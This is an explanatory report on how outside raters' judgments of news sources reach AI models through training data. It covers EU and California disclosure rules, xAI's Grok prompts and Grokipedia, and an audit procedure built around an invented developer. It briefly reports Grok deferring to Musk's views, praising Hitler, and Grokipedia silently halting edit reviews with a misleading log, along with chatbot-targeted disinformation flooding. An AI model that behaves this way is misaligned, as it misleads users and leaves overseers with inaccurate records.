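The template has three parts. The first covers basic facts, such as the developer's name and the approximate amount of data. The second covers sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, text collected from the web, users' data and synthetic data. For web text, the developer lists the top 10% of sites by the amount of content it collected. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. The third part covers processing, mainly how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

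Almost none of these requirements cover Larkfield's filter. The list of sites shows only those Larkfield collected most from, so a small paper like the *Ledger* would be missing with or without the filter. A reader might notice that a site as large as the *Daily Mail*'s was missing, but would not learn why. The processing section requires Larkfield to describe measures such as blocklists and classifiers only if they remove illegal content, and unreliable journalism is mostly legal. Describing other processing is optional. The licensed scores might not appear under licensed data either, because Larkfield used them to choose its training text and did not train on them.

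The fact-check labels are training data, so the summary has to cover them, but perhaps only vaguely. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data they used of that type, such as text. LIAR, the PolitiFact dataset, has 12,836 short statements. At about 20 tokens each, that comes to some 257,000 tokens. If Larkfield also trained on the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, LIAR's share would be

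257,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000002%

LIAR would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than a million, so Larkfield could cover it in a general description of its smaller datasets. A threshold based on size makes sense for copyright, the summary's main purpose, because a larger dataset usually contains more people's work. But size is a poor guide to how much a dataset influences a model's judgments, since a small set of post-training examples can change behaviour a great deal.

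The Act also requires developers to keep much more detailed technical documentation, which the public never sees. It must cover where their data came from and "curation methodologies", including cleaning and filtering, so Larkfield would have to describe its filter there. Developers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. Developers of free, open-source models still have to publish the summary, but they are exempt from this documentation unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

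These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closest to making Larkfield tell the public about its fact-check labels. It applies to generative AI systems that people in California can use, if the developer has released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary must cover a dozen items, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it did any "cleaning, processing, or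 other modification" and for what purpose. Fine-tuning counts as training, so the law covers the fact-check labels.

Dropping low-scoring sites very probably counts as processing. Larkfield would then have to say that it filtered its web data and why, though "to improve quality" might be a sufficient reason. The law also refers to datasets used in a system's "development", which could include a list of scores that the model never trained on. If such a list is included, Larkfield would have to identify the rater as its source or owner. No court seems to have decided this.

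Developers' disclosures so far have been very general. OpenAI and Anthropic describe broad categories, such as public web pages, data from partners, users' data and synthetic data. They don't list the sites they left out or name any outside rater. Larkfield could do the same without attracting attention, and readers could not tell it apart from a developer that had used no ratings.

Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, days before it took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, and that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, finding that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any. The ruling left the law in force but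 did not settle whether it is constitutional.

The trade-secret argument matters most for inherited verdicts. A rival could learn something useful from a full account of Larkfield's cleaning methods, and the *Ledger* could learn from the same account why it was left out of the model's training data. The free-speech argument looks weaker against a requirement to disclose facts. EFF and its co-signatories quote an analysis by the legal site Lawfare that finds disclosure laws are on "firmer footing" when they require facts like data sources than when they require developers to assess their own bias.

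### The answers compared

| Rule | Must Larkfield disclose the filter? | And the fact-check labels? | To whom? | Must it name the rater and the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal (not final or binding) | Only if users would expect otherwise | Only if users would expect otherwise | Users, prominently | Unclear |
| Federal procurement | If the agency asks about training | If the agency asks about training | The agency | Only if asked |
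| EU public summary | No | Yes, in general terms | The public | No |
| EU technical documentation | Yes | Yes | The AI Office on request; other companies in less detail | Probably, for the AI Office |
| California AB 2013 | Probably | Yes, in summary | The public | Perhaps the rater, but not the cut-off |

### What the rules miss

None of these rules requires a developer to look for verdicts that its model absorbed from ordinary web text. A developer could truthfully list every large source it used and still not know that training on them had led its model to treat the *Ledger* as unreliable. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* proposes broader duties, under which companies would disclose the values embedded in their systems, their data sources and their methods of testing for bias. Disclosing the testing methods might reveal an absorbed verdict, but only if somebody had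 tested for it.

Verdicts from another company's tools are also hard to see. If Larkfield trained on FineWeb-Edu, its EU summary would probably have to name that corpus, and a reader could then look up how Llama's ratings had shaped it. If the corpus were private, the reader couldn't look up whose ratings had shaped it. An investigator can demand more information, as Missouri's attorney general tried to do in 2025, but most chatbot users can't.

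The *Ledger* has no right to hear from Larkfield under any of these rules, which protect consumers, copyright holders, government buyers and regulators. A publisher might find a sentence about filtering on Larkfield's website, but Larkfield doesn't have to say which sites it dropped or consider a complaint from one of them.

### Duties on raters

The *Ledger* might do better with a law that applied to the rater. The EU has one for ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2, 2026. Agencies that sell these ratings in the EU generally need permission to operate, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. They must publish their methods, manage conflicts of interest, keep ratings separate from businesses such as consulting, and handle complaints. They must also let a company point out factual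 errors before they first issue its rating. The regulation does not prescribe a method, and it forbids the authorities to interfere with the content of ratings.

That last rule avoids much of the trouble with the FTC's proposal, because a supervisor can check whether an agency followed its published method without deciding whether a company deserves its score. Publishing the method will not make the agencies agree, though. Berg and colleagues found that agencies differ mainly in how they measure each attribute, and an outsider needs the underlying data to check those measurements.

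The regulation doesn't cover news ratings. NewsGuard voluntarily does some of what the regulation would require, such as publishing its criteria and weights and contacting publishers before failing them. A similar law in the United States would face a First Amendment challenge, because a news rating is journalism or very close to it.

Duties on raters and duties on developers solve different problems. A law modelled on the ESG regulation could help the *Ledger* get a mistaken score of 45 corrected to 65, but it would not require the rater to tell the *Ledger* that Larkfield had bought the score, or require Larkfield to check whether the score had changed.

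## Whether to keep, disclose, audit or remove inherited verdicts

Whatever the law requires, a developer that finds an inherited verdict in its model has to decide whether to keep, disclose, audit or remove it. Elon Musk's xAI has come closest to trying to remove such verdicts. Musk has complained that its chatbot, Grok, which answers questions on his social network X, relies on the wrong sources. When Grok cited Media Matters, he told it "Your sourcing is terrible", according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*.

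### Telling Grok to distrust the media

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources" that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. When a user asked who spread the most disinformation on X, Grok answered that it lacked the data to be sure but that Musk was "a notable contender" (Euronews, 2025). An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025), and the company removed it. Grok then answered "Elon Musk". The instruction had made the answer vaguer without removing the association between Musk and disinformation, which the model may have learned in training.

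xAI made a broader attempt that July. The new prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", Fortune (2025) reported. This is narrower than it may sound, because it covers opinions and not factual reporting. On July 11 xAI went further and told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", according to The Decoder.

The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under successive prompts. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). The test can't isolate the effect of the line about the media because the prompts changed in several ways at once. One version also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, after which Grok praised Hitler.

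New preferences also appeared. The Decoder reported that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions about abortion or immigration, although xAI had prompted it to look for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". xAI then told Grok not to base its answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that xAI also told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on its own identity and behaviour. xAI made that change because Grok had been telling users that its surname was Hitler.

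xAI wrote these instructions itself and put them in a prompt, so they aren't inherited verdicts. They replaced few of the outside raters' judgments with the developer's. *@Grok Is This True?* examined about 1.7 million requests from February to September 2025 in which X users asked Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check posts. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers had in earlier research.

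In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports later figures from this research, covering 188 posts, in which Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok has also kept citing professional fact-checkers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) analyses replies from the year up to August 2026 in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's own Persian-language fact-checking service.

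### What came into Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which Musk presented as an alternative to a Wikipedia he called biased. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the 885,000 articles Grokipedia launched with to their Wikipedia counterparts, using Wikipedia editors' list of sources.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
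|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Grokipedia's defenders could object that this measures it by the verdicts it was meant to escape. However, Lin and colleagues' merged expert ratings gave a similar result. Some citations also look bad without a rating, such as the 42 to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, though those 42 are a tiny share of the total.

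*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compares the kinds of source that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite, rather than the sources' ratings. An October 2026 update covering 1,000 heavily edited topics found that journalism supplied 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic work supplied about 27% and 10%. Grokipedia's share of citations to advocacy groups and think tanks was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share of citations to user-generated content, such as posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Grokipedia clearly still prefers some kinds of source to others, though these shares don't measure accuracy, since a think tank can be right and a journal article wrong.

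In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier to estimate whether the author of each sentence in a politician's biography supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of Democratic ones did. Among current and former members of Congress, a biography's apparent slant varied about twice as much with the politician's voting record on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were further left than on Wikipedia and the most conservative politicians' were further right, as if Grok had written each from the viewpoint of the politician's supporters. Koch and Posztos detected no extra slant in favor of Republicans whom Musk's political action committee had backed.

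The classifier can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. Another study also found smaller differences, though it covered only opening sections. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), more than three-quarters of the people and groups studied received much the same treatment in both encyclopedias.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles about government members around the world. The models labeled 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Even Grok rated Grokipedia less neutral, though by the smallest margin of the four.

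Replacing the sources also introduced new false claims about individuals. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta writes that her original Grokipedia entry accused her Stanford team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which she says never happened. The entry's source was Mike Benz, the activist who fears that NewsGuard could control which sources AI uses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

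The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models do not define "reliable", though neither company has told its models to distrust the press. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Its "chain of command" determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, but not whose factual claims it should believe.

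In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training and calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should be balanced on genuinely contested questions, without creating false balance where the evidence is clear. It should also apply "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". MRC Free Speech America (2026) objects that the document does little to explain how Claude identifies such websites.

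That objection is fair, and it applies to OpenAI too. A model told to avoid "unreliable websites" without a list or a method for identifying them will use whatever it learned in training, including any inherited verdicts. Such a rule therefore strengthens verdicts that the developer hasn't examined.

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness doesn't measure inherited verdicts either. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political positions and compares how well the model handles each. A model could do equally good work for both sides and still treat everything in the *Harbor Ledger* as not credible. On this test, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

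Anthropic is more specific about elections. It said a banner would direct American users who asked Claude about voting in the 2026 midterms to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Choosing TurboVote is also a judgment about which source to trust, but users can see it and critics can object to that specific choice.

### The case for keeping verdicts

Most people can't check a news report themselves, so they rely partly on the publisher's reputation. A rater who has read hundreds of a site's stories knows things about the site that a model can't learn from a single story, so removing that knowledge would make the model's answers worse.

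A study led by Matthew DeVerna tested language models on thousands of claims that PolitiFact had rated. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of a maximum of 1 without help. Web search helped a little, and curated evidence helped much more. That evidence was PolitiFact's own summaries, so the study partly measured whether a model can recover PolitiFact's verdict from PolitiFact's reasons. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checks can also greatly improve a model's answers when they enter its training data.

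As with fact-checkers' labels, a model can retain a verdict from training without its reasons or its date. The argument for keeping verdicts is therefore much stronger when they are in a list that software consults during retrieval, which the rater can update, than when they are stored in a model's weights.

### The case for disclosing them

Disclosure lets people outside the company find mistakes. In February 2025, users who could read Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump objected to it, and it was gone within days.

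Nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read a prompt, which is a few pages of English. Even for prompts, voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a line in the prompt, but Willison could not find that line in the prompt history the company had published.

Disclosure can also make people less willing to accept a correct verdict. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that the chatbot was Grok, their reactions split along party lines. If NewsGuard's name had the same effect, some readers would reject an accurate warning because of who issued it. Even so, it is hard to defend hiding a rater's name to make people believe its verdicts.

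### The case for auditing and correcting

An audit is meant to keep a model's useful judgments and correct the rest. It is less demanding than the other options because a developer can decide whether its model treats a particular outlet or claim wrongly without deciding whether raters are good in general.

Someone still has to define "wrongly", and judges differ a great deal. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, DeepSeek called 86.9% of the encyclopedia articles neutral and Claude called 25% neutral. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them had avoided the request, while Claude failed the same pair. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots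 Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been about bias or the choice of sources, where the result depends most on Forum AI's standard.

Comparisons vary less between judges than absolute scores do. The four judges gave different counts of neutral articles, but all of them found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

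A developer may also block the questions a model failed in a test instead of correcting the model. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, which protects only people who ask exactly the same ones.

### The case for neutralising, and whether it is neutral

Neutralising an inherited verdict means cancelling its effect, so that the outlet's name no longer changes the model's answer. The main argument for doing this is fairness. If the *Ledger* publishes council minutes that prove its story, the story deserves belief whatever a rater thought of the paper, and Liao and Cao's experiment showed how easily an outlet's name can outweigh good sourcing. A penalty that nobody disclosed and that the paper can't appeal against is also hard to justify to the *Ledger*. Telling a model to ignore the source has worked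 in some experiments and failed in others.

The model would still have to decide how far to believe a report it couldn't check. Take an invented case in which three newspapers report that a bridge is open and 20 websites run by one propagandist report that it is closed. If the model treats all 23 as independent sources that are right 60% of the time, each report moves the log-odds by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The websites win by 17 reports:

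17 × 0.41 ≈ 6.9

This leads the model to assign a 99.9% probability to the bridge being closed. If it instead treated the newspapers as right 95% of the time and the websites as right 50% of the time, the log-odds would be 3 × 2.94, or 8.8, in favour of the bridge being open.

Trusting all sources equally is therefore a verdict too. It rates the newspapers and the propagandist as equally reliable, so whoever publishes most determines the answer. Changing the shared trust level doesn't help, because at 95% the websites outweigh the newspapers by more, and at 50% the model learns nothing from any news.

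Counting the 20 websites as one source would partly solve this problem. The newspapers would then outnumber the websites by three reports to one, and even with equal trust in every source, the model would assign a 69% probability to the bridge having been open. This requires no judgment about anyone's accuracy, but it does require knowing that one person runs all 20 sites, which usually means relying on an outside investigator.

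### How much flooding the web achieves

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard argued that the network exists mainly to influence chatbots, and reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

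Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn about them. The references were concentrated on questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attributed the results to gaps in the available information rather than a successful manipulation campaign. NewsGuard used different questions, including prompts written to draw out false claims, so its figure is less representative of ordinary use.

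NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks of them. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

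The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely to fail completely than the search engines, which counted as failing only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they were tested on, while Bing's failed more than half the time.

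NewsGuard has a financial interest in the result because it sells both a catalogue of false claims and tests of chatbots. It also chose the stories and wrote the answer key. But NPR graded the answers, and a result this good for chatbots does little to promote NewsGuard's remedy. The result is also closer than it appears to that of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January. Google's complaint that such questions are rare in practice is reasonable and applies to both tests.

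The stories were too recent for most of the models to have trained on fact-checks of them, but the models could have learned in training which outlets to doubt. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. This answer may reflect a useful source prior, although ChatGPT could also have taken the point from a page it retrieved. According to NewsGuard, DeepSeek instead cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false figure when answering a question about the petition in Mandarin.

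Wack told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which agrees with Alyukov and colleagues. Neutralising a model's prior judgments of sources would probably do little harm on a subject that hundreds of newspapers cover, because most of the coverage would still be right. It would do the most harm on obscure subjects, where a few dubious sites can be the majority. Lawfare reports that state propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, so a model that ignored sources' names and judged only their style could mistake propaganda for news there too.

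### What happened when US regulators dropped credit ratings

American financial regulators have already tried to remove outside raters' verdicts from a system that depended on them. Before 2008, many federal rules let banks and investment funds treat highly rated bonds as safe. But the rating agencies had given top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to find its rules that relied on credit ratings and replace those references with another standard of creditworthiness.

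The agencies chose several substitutes. National banks now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to repay, and money-market funds must likewise decide that what they buy carries minimal credit risk. For many mortgage-backed and similar securities, bank regulators adopted a formula based partly on how many of the underlying loans are in arrears. For foreign governments' debt, they still relied on an outside rater, using country risk classifications from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

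When Congress removed references to ratings from the rules, it made banks responsible for their own judgments, and a downgrade no longer automatically triggers consequences under those rules. But the reform did much less to reduce the influence of ratings. Banks and funds may still consult them, private contracts and investment mandates still refer to them, and the three largest agencies still issue well over 90% of all ratings.

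US bank rules also include an example of equal trust. Under the 2013 capital rule, an ordinary corporate loan had a risk weight of 100% whoever the borrower was. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank needed $8 of capital for each $100 it lent. The international Basel standard allowed weights from 20% for the best-rated companies to 150% for the worst, or $1.60 to $12 of capital per $100. The flat rule avoids relying on rating agencies, but its capital requirement gives a bank no reason to prefer a sound borrower to a riskier one that pays more interest.

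State insurance regulators, whom Section 939A doesn't cover, began replacing ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock in 2009. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds. The main reason was that the new system no longer required insurers to hold capital against unexpected losses on mortgage securities. The regulators had relaxed the standard when they changed the rater, and a developer that switches ratings suppliers could easily do the same.

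Removing inherited verdicts from an AI model is harder than removing credit ratings from regulations. Officials could search the rule book for the words "credit rating", but a developer can search only its filters and labels, not its model's weights.

### Using several raters, or letting users choose

A developer could combine verdicts from several raters instead of relying on one rater or using none. Averaging the verdicts leaves in any bias the raters share, so how they are combined matters.

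Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts, offers an alternative to averaging. It models each person's rating of a note roughly as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one political side likes a note, the last term explains most of its good ratings and the helpfulness term stays low. X displays a note only when the helpfulness term is high, which normally requires approval from people who usually disagree. A developer could score news outlets this way with a politically mixed panel. But many accurate notes on divisive subjects never appear, a problem that *Fact-check?* examines, and many outlets would likewise get no score. People who usually disagree can also make the same mistake.

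Alternatively, users could choose a rater in the chatbot's settings. This is practical during retrieval, when software can apply any list the user picks, but it can't undo what the model learned in training. Letting users choose might also divide people further. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* expresses hope that AI could restore a shared picture of reality, but warns that people may seek out models that reinforce their own views.

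To some extent, people already choose whose verdicts they get when they choose a chatbot. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. When both chatbots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and directly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. Letting users choose raters would at least be more transparent than having them choose between chatbots, particularly if the chatbot also showed where the rejected raters disagreed.

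### An audit, step by step

Larkfield, the invented company that left the *Harbor Ledger* out of its training data because of a score of 45, could audit its model as follows.

It starts with an inventory of every list, label and scoring tool that affected the model, including those that came with other people's data. Part of it might look like this:

| Item | Where Larkfield used it | Whose judgment | Date |
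|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability scores, cut-off 60 | Choosing pretraining text | A news rater | March 2026 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pretraining text | Llama 3, rating pages as educational | 2024 |
| List of false claims | Rewards in post-training | Fact-checkers | May 2026 |
| Answer grader | Rewards in post-training | Another company's model | Unknown |

Larkfield can use the dates to find verdicts that may be out of date, and the "unknown" to see where to ask questions. The inventory can't include verdicts that the model learned from ordinary web pages, so Larkfield also has to test the model's behaviour.

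For the name-swap test, it shows the model *Ledger* stories under the *Ledger*'s name and under that of another paper, the *Valley Courier*, and asks how likely the main claim is to be true. Say the model's typical answer is 80% with the *Courier*'s name and 50% with the *Ledger*'s. (All the numbers here are invented.) The gap in log-odds is

ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 1.39

Some gap may be justified. Larkfield therefore hires reporters to check 400 randomly chosen stories from each paper, without telling them which paper published which story. They find that the *Courier* was right in 360 cases (90%) and the *Ledger* in 320 (80%). The papers' records justify a gap of

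ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 0.81

The model discounts the *Ledger* by 0.58 too much in log-odds. If it gives a story from the *Courier* an 80% chance of being true, it should give the same story from the *Ledger* about 64%, not 50%. With 400 stories per paper, the 95% confidence interval for the justified gap is about 0.40 to 1.22, so the excess is probably real but could be quite small. Checking that many stories is expensive, and Larkfield could afford it for only a few dozen outlets.

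It should also run the swap on tasks where the name should not matter, such as checking whether the figures in a story add up. No gap is justified on those tasks, so neutralising is clearly the right aim.

Next, Larkfield compares the model's ratings of many outlets with those of several raters. If the raters disagree about the *Ledger*, it can check which criteria they disagree on. The raters' mistakes are especially useful evidence of inheritance. If a rater once gave 30 outlets the wrong scores and later corrected them, a model that still reproduces the old scores very probably inherited them, because the outlets' general reputations wouldn't explain the same 30 errors.

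To test whether the rater's pages contribute to the gap, Larkfield trains two small models on the same text with different pages removed. One corpus leaves out the rater's pages and any that quote its scores, and the other leaves out the same number of random pages. Because training runs vary, Larkfield repeats this several times and gives every model the name-swap test. A smaller gap without the rater's pages would show that those pages matter. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a small model may be too weak to show the effect and the corpus would still contain articles by people who had followed the verdict. Larkfield can test its fact-check labels by repeating only the post-training without them, which takes less computation. It could also estimate which training texts most affected a particular answer. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out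 that this is possible for someone with access to both the model and its corpus.

The last step is to give people a way to correct errors, and Grokipedia shows how this can fail. Readers could suggest changes through a form, and in the early months Grok typically decided within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that decisions stopped around April 24, 2026, and that 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. The log of past decisions was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March made some accepted edits appear as rejected. By August, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so its uncorrected errors might also reach people who had never visited it.

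Larkfield would need a named person who must answer the *Ledger* by a fixed date, and a public log that nobody rewrites. It would also have to tell the *Ledger* what Larkfield can fix now and what must wait. If the rater raises the paper's score from 45 to 65, Larkfield can spend that same day updating any list it uses during retrieval, but it can't return the *Ledger*'s articles to the training data until it trains its next model. It should then repeat the name-swap test on that model to see whether the gap has fallen from 1.39 towards 0.81.
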